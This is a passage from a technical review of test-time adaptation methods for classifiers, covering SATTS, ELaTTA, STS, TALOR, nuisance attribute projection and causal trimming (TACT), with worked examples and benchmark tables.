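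Part of the harm probably comes from the learning rate. Zimmel and colleagues ran SSA at 0.01, ten times its default. The same rate had made SSA perform worse than the unadapted network on SVHN to MNIST. The comparison shows that SSA can do serious damage with poor settings, but not how it would perform with its usual ones.

SATTS stores eight labelled source examples, so it needs more from the source than SSA does. It chooses examples whose features span as large a volume as possible, a criterion called D-optimality. Among the four training pictures, the centred features (3, 1) and (1, 3) span a parallelogram with an area of 8, while (3, 1) and (−3, −1) lie on one line and span no area. Checking every possible set would take too long, so SATTS rescales the leading principal scores to equal variance and adds one example at a time, each time picking the one that extends furthest in directions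 not covered by the ones already chosen.

The stored examples have three uses:

- They provide source statistics for a matching loss like SSA's. The main text says that all the source statistics come from these examples, but the appendix takes the means and variances from a larger validation set. The larger set would be safer, because eight examples chosen for their spread would overstate the variances.
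- They keep the network close to its original behaviour. SATTS adds its prediction error on the eight examples to the loss, so it penalizes updates that spoil predictions on the source.
- They help to choose the learning rate. SATTS tries six values and estimates the target error of each from the errors on the stored examples, giving more weight to examples whose features are common in the target. This estimate relies on covariate shift, and it will be poor if none of the examples resembles the target.

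The learning rate made a large difference. On the motor task, the error fell from 0.336 to 0.204 when Zimmel and colleagues added the stored examples to SSA but kept the learning rate at 0.01, and to 0.109 when they also used SATTS to choose the rate. On metal forming, the same two changes reduced the error from 0.215 to 0.195 and then to 0.157. Weighting the examples also mattered, because the motor task's error was still 0.203 when they chose the rate with the lowest unweighted error on the examples.

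SATTS improved results on three of the four tasks by 1% to 3%, but took nearly twice as long to run as SSA. Adaptation could barely reduce the error on the motor task, where even the model chosen with labels had an error of 0.108, compared with 0.109 without adaptation. The motor task also had the smallest measured difference between source and target outputs.

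## Moving a feature along principal directions while the network stays fixed

SSA and SATTS adjust the network's normalization layers, which requires backward passes through the network. Three newer methods keep the weights fixed. ELaTTA adds a combination of source principal directions to each image's feature, and TALOR subtracts an estimate of how far the shift has moved the feature. STS works with CLIP and moves the embeddings of the class names instead. Each method can correct errors only in the directions it uses, so its success depends on how much of the displacement lies along them.

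### ELaTTA: searching for a confident prediction

Luo and colleagues released ELaTTA in 2025 and revised it in October 2026. For a test feature z, it looks for 16 coefficients p that minimize the entropy of the head's prediction for

z + Vp,

where the columns of V are the 16 leading directions of the source features. In its basic form, it starts afresh for every picture and needs no batch.

The search uses CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), an optimizer that needs no gradients. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, describes how it repeatedly samples from a Gaussian with mean m, covariance matrix C and step size σ. Each round has four steps:

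1. Draw several candidates, each equal to m plus σ times a random vector with covariance C.
2. Evaluate the candidates and rank them.
3. Move m to a weighted average of the best candidates, giving better ones more weight.
4. Stretch C along the directions of the successful steps. Increase σ if recent moves of m point the same way, and reduce it if they cancel out.

Suppose there are only two coefficients and m starts at (0, 0). The first round samples (1.5, 0), (0.3, 1.2), (0, −0.9) and (−1, 0.5), and the resulting predictions have entropies of 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3 on the two samples with the lowest entropy, m moves to (1.1, 0.4), and the next round samples around that point. Only the ranking of the entropies matters, so multiplying them all by ten would give the same m.

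ELaTTA draws 12 candidates in each of eight rounds and keeps the prediction with the lowest entropy among all 96. The 16-by-16 covariance matrix C has 136 distinct entries, which is a lot to learn from 96 candidates, so most of the benefit probably comes from moving the mean rather than adapting C.

### Results with one picture at a time

The table shows a vision transformer's percentage accuracy when ELaTTA resets after every image. ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected test set for the same classes, ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.

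| Test set | No adaptation | ELaTTA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 55.03 | 57.82 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 75.49 | 78.15 |
| ImageNet-R | 59.49 | 65.29 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 44.89 | 47.73 |
| Clean ImageNet | 85.16 | 87.05 |

Across V2, R and Sketch, the average rose from 59.96% to 63.72%. On ImageNet-C, the closest competing method was SURGEON, which uses backpropagation and reached 56.93%. T3A, which adjusts the head's class prototypes, did slightly better than ELaTTA on Sketch, at 48.44%.

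On 50,000 images with Gaussian noise, ELaTTA corrected 2,161 wrong predictions and made 446 correct ones wrong. About 95% of the predictions stayed correct or stayed wrong.

ELaTTA had more difficulty with low-contrast pictures, raising accuracy from 32.0% to 36.0%. MEMO, which updates the whole network using altered copies of a single picture, reached 69.6%. The pictures therefore still contained the information needed to classify them, but ELaTTA could not recover it from the last feature.

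The improvement on clean pictures, which was larger in smaller networks, is harder to explain. ResNet-50 rose from 70.74% to 76.71%, and MobileNet-V4, a network designed for phones, rose from 71.04% to 79.91%. Both gained more on clean pictures than on ImageNet-C, where their average gains were 2.83 and 1.89 points. A clean picture has no displacement to undo, so some of the benefit must have another source, such as deciding between classes with nearly equal scores. A gain of nearly nine points without labels or any shift is surprising enough to need independent replication.

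ELaTTA needs little computation and memory because it repeats only the head. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, it took 754 milliseconds per picture, compared with 663 without adaptation. MEMO needs about 65 times as much computation as ELaTTA and 12 times as much memory.

The method also works outside vision. Luo and colleagues applied it to a network that recognises spoken keywords, using two of 32 directions. At the highest level of background noise, accuracy rose from 49.65% to 57.15%.

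### What the gain depends on

The source basis alone doesn't guarantee a gain. The next table compares ways of searching the same 16 directions for low entropy on ImageNet-C.

| Search | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.03 |
| Descent with gradients estimated from entropy values | 53.61 |
| Best of the draws from a fixed Gaussian | 54.12 |
| Gradient descent by backpropagation | 55.52 |
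| A simpler evolution strategy, (1+1)-ES | 55.73 |
| CMA-ES | 57.82 |

Two of these searches do worse than no adaptation, even though they reduce the same quantity in the same directions.

Accuracy depends on how many rounds of CMA-ES are run. Two rounds hardly change it, and eight give the best result, but after ten it falls below that of the unadapted model. Luo and colleagues found that the direction that lowers entropy agrees less with the direction that lowers the true classification loss as the search continues past its best point. They chose the number of rounds using labelled corrupted pictures, which an operator wouldn't have, but the same setting also improved results on the other image datasets, so it isn't specific to ImageNet-C.

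Computing the basis from more source pictures made the results more consistent without raising average accuracy. With 30 pictures, accuracy varied by about a point from draw to draw, compared with 0.16 points for 5,000.

The exact coefficients don't matter much for most corruptions. When Luo and colleagues allowed each coefficient only two possible values, which left 65,536 possible corrections, average accuracy fell by only 0.19 points, to 57.63%. Accuracy rose slightly on 13 of the 15 corruptions but fell by 6.8 points on fog.

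### Streams of single pictures and batches of 64

ELaTTA can also run online, starting each search from the coefficients it chose for the previous picture. This raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C to 59.79%. Several methods that update more of the model collapsed under the same rule:

| Method | One picture at a time, online (%) | Batches of 64, online (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.03 | 55.03 |
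| ZOA | 0.06 | 58.46 |
| ROID | 0.08 | 60.93 |
| FOA | 1.39 | 61.60 |
| CAZO | 58.14 | 63.21 |
| ELaTTA | 59.79 | 59.53 |

CoTTA, another online method, also fell to near chance when given one picture at a time. Its accuracy was 0.15%, while random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. Luo and colleagues attribute the collapse to errors that build up. A bad prediction distorts an update, the updated model makes worse predictions, and the batch has no other pictures to average out the error. ELaTTA carries over only 16 numbers from one picture to the next, and it starts each search from the new picture's original feature.

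ROID, ZOA and FOA all improve on the unadapted model with batches of 64, so their collapse is due more to the batch size than to a general weakness. SAR, which skips unreliable pictures, reached 59.47% on the single-picture stream. But on DomainNet-126, a dataset of photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches, it fell to about 5% or less, while the unadapted networks averaged between 50% and 59%.

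Batches help CAZO by five points but do not help ELaTTA, which must use one set of coefficients for all 64 pictures. Suppose the shift moves one picture's feature by (2, 0) and another's by (0, 2). Separate corrections could cancel both displacements, but the best shared correction, (−1, −1), leaves errors of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), halving the squared error. Adding the same vector to every feature also leaves the differences between features unchanged, so it cannot separate pictures whose features the corruption has pushed together.

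Using only 16 directions is a further limit, because the coefficients can't affect the error in the other 752. CAZO instead changes small layers inside the network. Later layers respond to those changes differently for different pictures, so shared settings don't shift every feature the same way. Two corruptions, reduced contrast and glass blur, account for about 85% of CAZO's lead over ELaTTA. FOA's lead over ELaTTA comes entirely from reduced contrast, and the two methods are level on the other 14 corruptions.

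CAZO's advantage may be larger than these figures suggest. *Curvature-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), which introduced CAZO, reports accuracies of 69.0% for CAZO, 65.8% for FOA and 55.5% without adaptation. Part of the difference may arise because Luo and colleagues never reset the methods between corruptions in this test.

### STS: moving the class names instead

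CLIP scores each class by the dot product z·t, where z is the picture's embedding and t is the embedding of the class name, both of length 1. Dafnis and Metaxas (2025), in *Test-Time Spectrum-Aware Latent Steering for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, leave z alone and shift the class embeddings. Their method, STS, computes its directions once and repeats the other steps for every picture:

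1. Compute the SVD of the matrix of class embeddings and keep the leading directions. A standard threshold, based on the matrix's shape and its median singular value, sets their number.
2. Make 63 randomly cropped and flipped copies of the test picture. Of the 64 views, keep the 10% with the most confident predictions.
3. Average the predicted probabilities over those views, and take one gradient step on the coefficients to reduce the entropy of the average. This entropy is low only if the views are confident and agree.
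4. Add the resulting shift Δ to every class embedding, rescale each to length 1, and classify the picture by averaging the predictions for the same views.

STS backpropagates only through the final comparison, not through CLIP's encoders. It takes 0.09 seconds per image, compared with 0.75 for prompt tuning, which adapts the text prompt by backpropagation. Dafnis and Metaxas do not centre the embeddings before the SVD, so the leading direction probably reflects what the class names have in common more than how they differ.

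All classes receive the same Δ, which would add the same amount, z·Δ, to every score and change no prediction. STS changes predictions only because it then rescales the embeddings, which turns each score into

(z·t + z·Δ)/‖t + Δ‖.

For example, suppose "lorry" has the embedding (1, 0), "car" has (0, 1) and the picture has (0.6, 0.8). The scores are 0.6 for lorry and 0.8 for car, so CLIP predicts a car. Adding a shift of (0, 0.5) to both name embeddings raises the scores to 1.0 and 1.2. The shifted embeddings have lengths of about 1.12 and 1.5, so rescaling them to unit length gives final scores of about 0.89 for lorry and 0.8 for car. The prediction changes to lorry, even though the shift was in the direction of "car".

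STS also sets its coefficients coarsely. It takes a single step with AdamW, whose first step, like Adam's, is about the size of the learning rate. Every coefficient therefore becomes roughly +0.005 or −0.005, much as in the two-valued version of ELaTTA.

On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, STS raised accuracy from 47.87% to 61.23%. The gains on ImageNet-V2, R and Sketch were smaller, between 2.0 and 3.3 percentage points. On ten datasets of specialised subjects such as flowers, aircraft and textures, average accuracy barely changed, from 63.58% to 63.86%, and accuracy on satellite images fell from 42.01% to 38.26%.

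It isn't clear how much of this comes from the shift, because STS also averages its predictions over several confident views, while unadapted CLIP uses one. Dafnis and Metaxas do not report the accuracy of averaging the same views with Δ set to zero. Their other tests suggest that the details of the shift matter little. On ImageNet-A, accuracy changed by 0.01 points when each class had its own coefficients, by at most 0.03 with up to five steps, and by 0.14 with a different rule for choosing the number of directions.

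### TALOR: predicting the drift from weak directions

Yang and colleagues designed TALOR, published in October 2026, for streams that also contain images from classes the network was never trained on. The network must classify images from known classes and flag the others. TALOR takes its basis from the SVD of the head's weights rather than from PCA of features. In a vision transformer, the SVD gives 353 high-gain directions, which strongly affect the class scores, and 415 low-gain ones.

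TALOR corrects only the high-gain coordinates, because Yang and colleagues found that restoring them from the clean picture recovered 97.0% of the lost accuracy for the transformer and 96.7% for a ResNet-50. Restoring the low-gain coordinates as well added only 1.2 points of accuracy for the transformer and 1.8 for the ResNet-50. This is an oracle test, since a deployed system doesn't have the clean picture and has to estimate the displacement.

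The estimate relies on the low-gain coordinates, which have little effect on the prediction but also move under the shift. If heavier grain moves both sets of coordinates, the low-gain ones indicate how much grain a picture has, and therefore how far its high-gain coordinates have probably moved.

For each batch of 64, TALOR works as follows:

1. Divide each feature by its length and compute its high-gain coordinates a and low-gain coordinates u.
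2. Split the batch softly into known and unknown classes. TALOR fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the squared length of u and treats the group with smaller values as unknown. Each picture gets a weight for each group, such as 0.8 and 0.2.
3. In each group, compute the weighted means μₐ and μᵤ. Then use ridge regression to find a matrix R that predicts a − μₐ from u − μᵤ.
4. Average the means and R with those from earlier batches, giving the current batch a weight of 0.1.
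5. Estimate each picture's drift, combining the two groups' estimates according to the picture's weights, and subtract it from a.
6. Rebuild the feature, restore its original length and pass it to the head.

Within one group, the estimated drift is

μₐ + Rᵀ(u − μᵤ).

The mean μₐ covers what the pictures share, and the regression term covers how each picture differs from the average. The ridge penalty is needed because 64 pictures are too few to determine the effects of 415 coordinates. Without it, the regression could fit the batch exactly, including the differences between classes.

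TALOR subtracts the whole batch mean, including whatever mean the clean features would have had. It doesn't store the source mean, so it can't subtract only the difference between the two.

### The shared-nuisance assumption

Regression finds whatever connects the two sets of coordinates, and that could include the class. Yang and colleagues therefore assume that, within each group and after centring,

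a = Lξ + s + noise and u = Tξ + noise.

ξ is the nuisance that the shift introduces, s is the useful variation between classes and pictures, and L and T are fixed matrices. The assumption also requires u to be uncorrelated with s and with the noise in a. The covariance between a and u then comes only from ξ, so with enough data the regression predicts only the nuisance part of a and leaves s unchanged.

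A one-dimensional example shows what happens when the assumption fails. Let ξ have variance 1 and s variance 3, with

a = 2ξ + s and u = ξ + noise of variance 0.25.

Without a penalty, the regression slope is the covariance divided by the variance, 2/1.25 = 1.6. For a picture with ξ = 1 and no noise, TALOR removes 1.6 of the 2 that the nuisance added. If u also contains 0.5s, the covariance rises to 3.5 and the variance to 2, so the slope becomes 1.75. Then for a picture with s = 2 and no nuisance or noise, a = 2 and u = 1, so TALOR subtracts 1.75 of the 2, almost all of the useful signal.

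Yang and colleagues tested the assumption on 5,000 pairs of clean and corrupted pictures for each corruption. On average, the low-gain coordinates explained 31% of the variation in high-gain drift, compared with 8% when the pairs were shuffled. They also measured how strongly the low-gain coordinates covary with the drift, relative to how strongly they covary with the clean high-gain coordinates. This ratio would be zero if the assumption held exactly, but it averaged 0.23, ranging from 0.08 for fog to 0.54 for brightness. The assumption is therefore only approximate, and it fits worst when the corruption is mild.

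The correction removed 28% of the squared drift in the high-gain directions, half through the mean and half through the regression. It removed 53% for fog but only 6% for brightness.

### Accuracy, unknown classes and unshifted data

On ImageNet-C at severity 5, with equal numbers of images from known and unknown classes, TALOR raised accuracy on the known classes from 49.8% to 55.9%. A similar network reached 84.5% on clean images, so TALOR closed roughly 18% of the gap. The oracle test measured the gain possible with perfect knowledge of the displacement, and most of that gain has yet to be achieved.

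The larger improvement is in detecting unknown classes, where Yang and colleagues report that TALOR raised the AUC from 68.0 to 83.5. The AUC is the percentage chance that a random picture from an unknown class gets a higher novelty score than a random one from a known class, so 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect.

Subtracting only the mean raised accuracy to 54.8%, while using only the regression gave 51.0% accuracy but an AUC of 80.8. The soft split matters less than either. Treating the whole batch as one group gave 55.6% accuracy and an AUC of 82.4, and even a perfect split would have given 55.7% and 86.3.

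TALOR can also be applied after a method that updates the network. Adding it to UniEnt, an entropy-based method designed to handle unknown classes, raised the AUC from 76.7 to 84.1 but accuracy only from 56.7% to 57.5%. The accuracy gain may be small because UniEnt had already corrected much of the drift that affects known classes.

Without any shift, TALOR raised accuracy only slightly, from 84.48% to 84.60%. Yang and colleagues also tested label shift on clean images, making the most common class up to 100 times as frequent as the rarest. Accuracy fell by at most 0.46 points.

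That second test is less demanding than it sounds because it has 1,000 classes. Even the most common class makes up less than 0.5% of the pictures, so the batch mean hardly moves towards any one class. The traffic camera has only three classes. If lorries rise to 40% of vehicles, the mean moves a long way towards their features, and TALOR would subtract part of what identifies them. The experiments do not cover such a case.

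### Where each method expects the displacement to be

| Method | Directions it can correct | What determines the correction | What it cannot correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELaTTA | 16 leading source directions | Low entropy | Anything in the other 752 directions |
| STS | Leading directions of the class embeddings | Confident agreement between views of one picture | Anything that one shift, common to all classes, cannot express |
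| TALOR | 353 high-gain directions of the head | The batch mean and the low-gain coordinates | Drift that is neither common to the batch nor linearly predictable |

ELaTTA assumes that the harmful displacement lies along the directions in which the source features varied most. TALOR assumes that it lies along the directions to which the head is most sensitive. The oracle test supports this directly, although 353 directions are nearly half the feature space. STS does not try to locate the picture's displacement and assumes that moving the class names can compensate for it.

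Low-contrast pictures show how much the choice of directions and objective can matter. On them, TALOR removed 46% of the squared high-gain drift, and the mean alone removed 39%. Much of the displacement was therefore common to all the pictures, and a shared shift can cancel that part. Yet ELaTTA's shared shift slightly lowered accuracy on low-contrast pictures. The two studies used differently trained transformers, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that sharing one correction across the batch was not the main problem. Restoring only ELaTTA's 16 coordinates from the clean pictures would show whether the directions or the entropy objective caused the drop, but Luo and colleagues do not report that test.

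## Removing nuisance directions

TALOR estimates how far the shift has moved each feature and subtracts that amount. A cruder correction removes the feature's whole component along a nuisance direction. This requires knowing the direction but not the displacement, but it also removes any useful information along that direction. It discards the leading principal components, which filtering and subspace matching keep. Engineers were removing nuisance directions long before the term "test-time adaptation" existed.

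### Drifting gas sensors and changing telephones

An electronic nose identifies a gas from the combined response of several sensors. The sensors age, so the same gas gives different readings a few months later, and recalibrating with many samples is expensive. Component correction, which Artursson and colleagues described in 2000, needs repeated measurements of only one reference gas. Because the gas stays the same, most of the variation between those measurements is drift. The method takes the first principal component of the measurements as the drift direction and removes it from every reading.

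Suppose an electronic nose has two sensors, and its readings for the reference gas drift from (10, 5) to (12, 6) to (14, 7) over several months. The drift direction is (2, 1)/√5. A second gas read (4, 7) when the sensors were new and reads (8, 9) now. Both readings have the same component, 10/√5 ≈ 4.47, along the remaining direction, (−1, 2)/√5, so keeping only that component removes the drift. But a third gas that read (6, 8) on new sensors also has this component, so the correction makes it indistinguishable from the second.

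The correction assumes that other gases drift in the same direction as the reference gas, so the choice of reference matters. *Investigation of Electronic Nose Sensor Drift Correction Methods* describes trials of several calibration gases for monitoring environmental odours. *Drift compensation of gas sensor array data by Orthogonal Signal Correction* compares component correction with a method that uses labelled samples to remove only variation unrelated to the label. The comparison used 17 sensors and three substances over ten months.

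Speaker verification has a similar problem. A system must decide whether two recordings come from the same person, but a different handset or telephone line also changes the recording. Solomonoff, Quillen and Campbell (2004), in *Channel compensation for SVM speaker recognition*, worked on this problem, and the technique that became standard is nuisance attribute projection (NAP). A developer collects several recordings from each of many speakers and turns each recording into a long vector. Subtracting each speaker's mean leaves the differences between recordings of the same person, and PCA finds the directions in which those differences are largest. With these directions as the columns of U, NAP replaces every vector v by

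v − UUᵀv.

The main assumption is that the nuisance fills only a small subspace, as Campbell and Karam (2010) state in *Simple and Efficient Speaker Comparison using Approximate KL Divergence*. They removed 64 directions from vectors with about 30,000 entries, and they recommend at least eight recordings per speaker for finding those directions.

*Analysis of Subspace Within-Class Covariance Normalization for SVM-based Speaker Verification* (Lu, Dong and colleagues, 2008) measured the benefit on a standard telephone test. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects speakers equally often. Removing 60 directions reduced it from 6.30% to 5.54%. Lu and colleagues warn that the removed directions also contain much information about who is speaking, especially when there are few recordings relative to the number of dimensions. A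 method that scales such directions down instead of deleting them reduced the rate to 5.10%, but it acted on 400 directions rather than 60.

### Why keeping and discarding can both be right

The total covariance of a labelled dataset is the sum of two parts:

C = C_between + C_within.

The covariance C is the sum of a between-class part, which comes from differences between the class means, and a within-class part, C_within, which comes from differences among examples of the same class. PCA on source features uses all of C, so its leading components may separate the classes. NAP uses only C_within, whose leading components describe how examples vary when the class stays fixed. Component correction also uses only within-class variation, but from a single class, the reference gas.

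Suppose the traffic camera's features have one axis for shape and one for light. Lorries and cars are equally common and lie at +3 and −3 on the shape axis, which gives it a variance of 9. Light varies independently of the class, with a variance of 4. PCA on the source features ranks shape first, so a method that keeps only the first component keeps shape. Copies of a single picture that differ only in brightness have no variance along the shape axis, so PCA on their features ranks light first. A method that discards this first component removes light and also keeps shape.

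The two methods give different results if the light in the training pictures varies more. With a variance of 16, light becomes the leading source component, so the method that keeps one component keeps light and loses shape, while the method that uses copies still discards light.

This second case can happen in real data. Lu and colleagues note that in a very large feature space, differences within speakers can dominate the total covariance, so that PCA on all the recordings finds almost the same directions as PCA on the within-speaker differences. The leading components of the whole dataset are then mostly nuisance variation. *Variability Compensated Support Vector Machines Applied to Speaker Verification* (Karam and Campbell, 2009) describes both NAP, which removes undesirable variation, and methods based on "speaker factors", which keep the directions in which speakers differ from one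 another.

### Causal trimming, step by step

Neither older method suits a stream of unlabelled pictures, because the operator has no reference gas and doesn't know which pictures show the same class. Test-time Adaptation by Causal Trimming (TACT; Liu et al., NeurIPS 2025) creates its own repeated measurements by altering each picture in ways that should leave the class unchanged.

TACT works with a head that stores one vector qⱼ per class, called a prototype. The score of class j is the dot product of the feature with qⱼ, so the prototypes are simply the rows of an ordinary linear head. For each test input, the method takes these steps:

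1. Make n altered copies of the input, for example 128 versions of a tissue slide with different staining.
2. Compute the features of the original and the copies, and run PCA on these n + 1 vectors.
3. Take the m leading directions e₁, …, eₘ and subtract the original feature's component along each, so that ẑ = z − Σ(z·eᵢ)eᵢ.
4. Subtract the components along the same directions from every class prototype.
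5. Average the trimmed prototypes over the batch, and update a running average over all batches so far.
6. Classify the input by the dot product of ẑ with each averaged prototype.

Step 4 would have no effect without step 5. The trimmed feature has no component along the removed directions, so its dot product with a prototype is the same whether or not those directions are also removed from the prototype. Trimming the prototypes matters only because step 5 averages them over inputs that produce different directions. If TACT has removed a direction for 80% of the inputs so far, the averaged prototypes keep 20% of their original component along it. Averaging therefore reduces the influence of directions that are often a nuisance, even for an input whose own copies did not reveal them.

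The running average makes TACT an online method, but a fairly safe one. It computes the directions from the copies' features, not the model's predictions, and always trims the original prototypes, so a wrong prediction can't distort later ones as it can in Tent. The average responds slowly to change because every batch has equal weight, and after 100 batches a new one contributes only 1%.

Liu and colleagues found that 128 or more copies worked well, but with few copies, the method often failed to identify the nuisance directions. This fits spiked covariance theory. For 129 vectors in 768 dimensions, the detection threshold is √(768/129) ≈ 2.4, so a nuisance direction has to stand out well from the other variation among the copies. Removing one direction was often enough, but ImageNet-R needed more.

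### The causal model

In the causal model behind TACT, only the distribution of the non-causal factors changes between training and use. For the causal factors X_C, which determine the label Y, both P(X_C) and P(Y | X_C) stay the same.

If P(Y | X_C) and P(X_C) are both fixed, the class proportions are fixed too. The model therefore excludes label shift, such as a rise in the share of lorries. One of the datasets that Liu and colleagues use doesn't meet this condition, because they list changes in the bird population among the causes of its shift. However, steps 1 to 3 treat each input separately and don't use the class proportions, so label shift doesn't necessarily harm the trimming itself.

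The method also works only if the network has learned the causal features, because otherwise removing the other features leaves nothing useful to classify with. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that ordinary training often teaches a network the causal features well, even when its predictions rely mostly on others.

Removing nuisance directions also assumes that each nuisance lies along a straight direction in feature space. The usual evidence comes from word vectors, where the step from "man" to "woman" resembles the step from "king" to "queen". Removing a nuisance that follows a curve would mean removing several directions, which increases the risk of losing something useful. Liu and colleagues did nothing to make their networks encode causal and non-causal factors along straight, perpendicular directions, so they regard the improvements as a sign that approximate separation is enough.

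### When removal corrects a prediction and when it spoils one

For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, let the decision vector w be the difference between the two prototypes. The model predicts +1 when z·w is positive. Writing αᵢ and γᵢ for the coordinates of z and w along eᵢ, the score splits into a removed part and a kept part:

z·w = R + K, where R = Σ αᵢγᵢ over i ≤ m and K = Σ αᵢγᵢ over i > m.

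After trimming, only K remains. Liu and colleagues prove that trimming corrects a mistake if yR < 0, yK > 0 and |R| > |K|. The second condition, that the kept directions favour the true class, is enough by itself. A mistake means that y(R + K) is negative, so if yK is positive, yR must be negative and larger in size.

For a prediction that was already right, there are two cases. If yR ≤ 0, the kept part must have produced the right answer by itself, and trimming preserves it. If yR > 0, the removed part was helping, and the result depends on what is left. Here Liu and colleagues introduce an ideal decision vector that uses only causal information and is always right, with coordinates ηᵢγᵢ. The prediction survives if the ideal vector still classifies the trimmed feature correctly and the learned vector agrees with it:

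sign(Σ ηᵢαᵢγᵢ) = sign(Σ αᵢγᵢ), with both sums over i > m.

Together these two requirements again amount to yK > 0.

If TACT removes the first axis from a positive example's feature (3, 1), it leaves (0, 1). Whether the example is then classified correctly depends on the decision vector.

| Decision vector | Score before | Score after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | −3 + 2 = −1 | 2 | The mistake is corrected |
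| (1, −0.5) | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | −0.5 | A correct answer is lost |

The loss in the second row has two possible explanations. The first axis may carry real information about the class, in which case removing it was a mistake. Or it may be a nuisance that happened to be correlated with the class. If most lorries in the training pictures were photographed at night, a network might recognise a lorry partly by the darkness. Removing the light axis would then make the network miss some lorries photographed at night but recognise some photographed at noon that it had missed before. Whether accuracy rises depends on how many pictures of each kind the camera takes.

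These proofs apply only when the feature and prototypes are trimmed along the same directions, so they don't cover the averaged prototypes that TACT uses. Averaging shrinks the kept directions by different amounts, which can also change a prediction. For example, if two kept directions contribute +1 and −0.5 and averaging shrinks the first contribution to 0.4, the total changes from 0.5 to −0.1.

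### Results on sound, slides, text and photographs

Liu and colleagues tested TACT on five datasets. Birdcalls contains bird recordings from different places, converted to images of the sound's frequencies over time. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides, some with tumours, that differ in staining, scanner and patient. CivilComments contains online comments to classify as toxic or not, and in its training data toxicity is associated with mentions of certain demographic groups. The last two, which Luo and colleagues also used to test ELaTTA, are ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions, and ImageNet-V2, which contains newly collected photographs.

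The table compares TACT with the best of three other methods that don't use backpropagation (T3A, FOA and LAME, which adjusts the predicted probabilities). All figures are percentages. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each bird species and averages the results, so rare species count as much as common ones. Worst-group accuracy is the network's lowest accuracy on any group of comments, with groups defined by demographic mention and toxicity.

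| Dataset | Metric | No adaptation | Best other method | TACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birdcalls | Macro F1 | 22.74 | 26.95 | 31.14 |
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy | 62.31 | 69.96 | 70.17 |
| CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy | 55.38 | 56.43 | 71.80 |
| ImageNet-R | Accuracy | 41.83 | 41.78 | 43.59 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Accuracy | 62.97 | 63.00 | 63.33 |

TACT scores highest on all five, although on Camelyon17 its lead over T3A is much smaller than the variation between T3A's runs. Liu and colleagues chose every method's settings using the test labels, so the scores show what each method can reach with ideal tuning.

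Both parts of the method contribute. On Birdcalls, trimming the features alone gave 25.91 and averaging the prototypes alone gave 27.36, compared with 31.14 for both together. On Camelyon17, trimming the features gave nearly all of the improvement, reaching 69.43 alone compared with 70.17 for both.

In larger networks, most of the improvements were similar, but the improvement on CivilComments shrank from 16.4 points to 2.1. The larger language model, BERT, already had a worst-group accuracy of 67.62% without adaptation, and TACT raised it to 69.76%, which is below the 71.80% that the smaller model reached with TACT. On ImageNet-R, FOA did better than TACT in the larger network, at 47.53% against 45.59%, but FOA's results varied by several points between runs.

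### How much depends on the alterations

The gains were largest on the three datasets where Liu and colleagues designed the alterations for a known cause of the shift. For Birdcalls, they varied the colours of the frequency pictures to imitate different microphone settings. For Camelyon17, they varied the colour of the stain. For CivilComments, they added a neutral sentence to each comment, such as a remark that the discussion concerns both men and women. This changes which groups the comment mentions without changing whether it is toxic. The two ImageNet datasets have no single known cause of shift, so they used AutoAugment and RandomAugment, two general-purpose collections of image changes. The improvements on these datasets were below two points.

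A comparison of alterations in Liu and colleagues' appendix complicates the idea that the designed alterations caused the larger gains.

| Alteration | Birdcalls | Camelyon17 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no adaptation) | 22.74 | 62.31 | 41.83 | 62.97 |
| Colour or stain changes | 31.14 | 70.17 | 41.78 | 61.88 |
| AutoAugment | 27.61 | 72.04 | 43.29 | 63.33 |
| RandomAugment | 32.19 | 79.71 | 43.59 | 62.99 |

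RandomAugment did about as well as the designed changes on Birdcalls and almost ten points better on Camelyon17, so the size of the gain may depend more on the dataset than on the design of the changes. The ImageNet networks had also been trained with AutoAugment's changes, which probably made them less sensitive to those changes and left TACT less to remove.

For the two general-purpose results on Camelyon17, Liu and colleagues kept the first principal component and removed components from the second onwards, because removing only the first lowered accuracy. They suspect that the first component contained causal information. This is plausible because RandomAugment can change the geometry of a picture as well as its colours, and the shape of tissue is relevant to the diagnosis. But an operator without labels would see only that this direction varied most among the copies, and could not tell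 that it should be kept.

The same problem arises with colour in ordinary photographs. Liu and colleagues say that their general-purpose alterations preserve the shape and structure of objects but change other causal features, such as the colour of a strawberry. If the copies of a strawberry picture range from red to green, TACT will tend to remove the direction that separates red fruit from green. When the copies differed only in colour, TACT did worse than no adaptation on both ImageNet datasets, by 1.09 points on ImageNet-V2, which suggests that colour was helping the networks classify the images.

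Liu and colleagues recommend identifying which features affect the label, proposing alterations that leave those features unchanged, and comparing the candidates on a small labelled sample of test data. The last step is sensible, but it requires labels, which are usually unavailable in test-time adaptation.

A developer who knows the nuisance before training can also train the network on altered copies. Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches and their combination.

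| Network | Birdcalls | Camelyon17 | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.74 | 62.31 | 55.38 |
| Ordinary training, then TACT | 31.14 | 70.17 | 71.80 |
| Training on altered copies | 29.86 | 74.09 | 64.60 |
| Training on altered copies, then TACT | 30.57 | 77.27 | 68.84 |

Training on altered examples was more effective than TACT on Camelyon17 and achieved most of TACT's improvement on Birdcalls. TACT still helped networks trained this way, but by 0.7 to 4.2 points instead of 7.9 to 16.4. TACT is therefore most useful when the operator can't retrain the network or learns of the nuisance only after deployment.

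### Other ways of finding and using the directions

Nuisance directions need not be at right angles to one another, as principal components always are, so Liu and colleagues tried independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions at any angle. It raised the Birdcalls score only to 25.53. They suggest that the features didn't meet its requirement of non-Gaussian components. They also tried leaving an input untrimmed if its copies varied too little along the leading directions, but no threshold for that variation improved on trimming every input.

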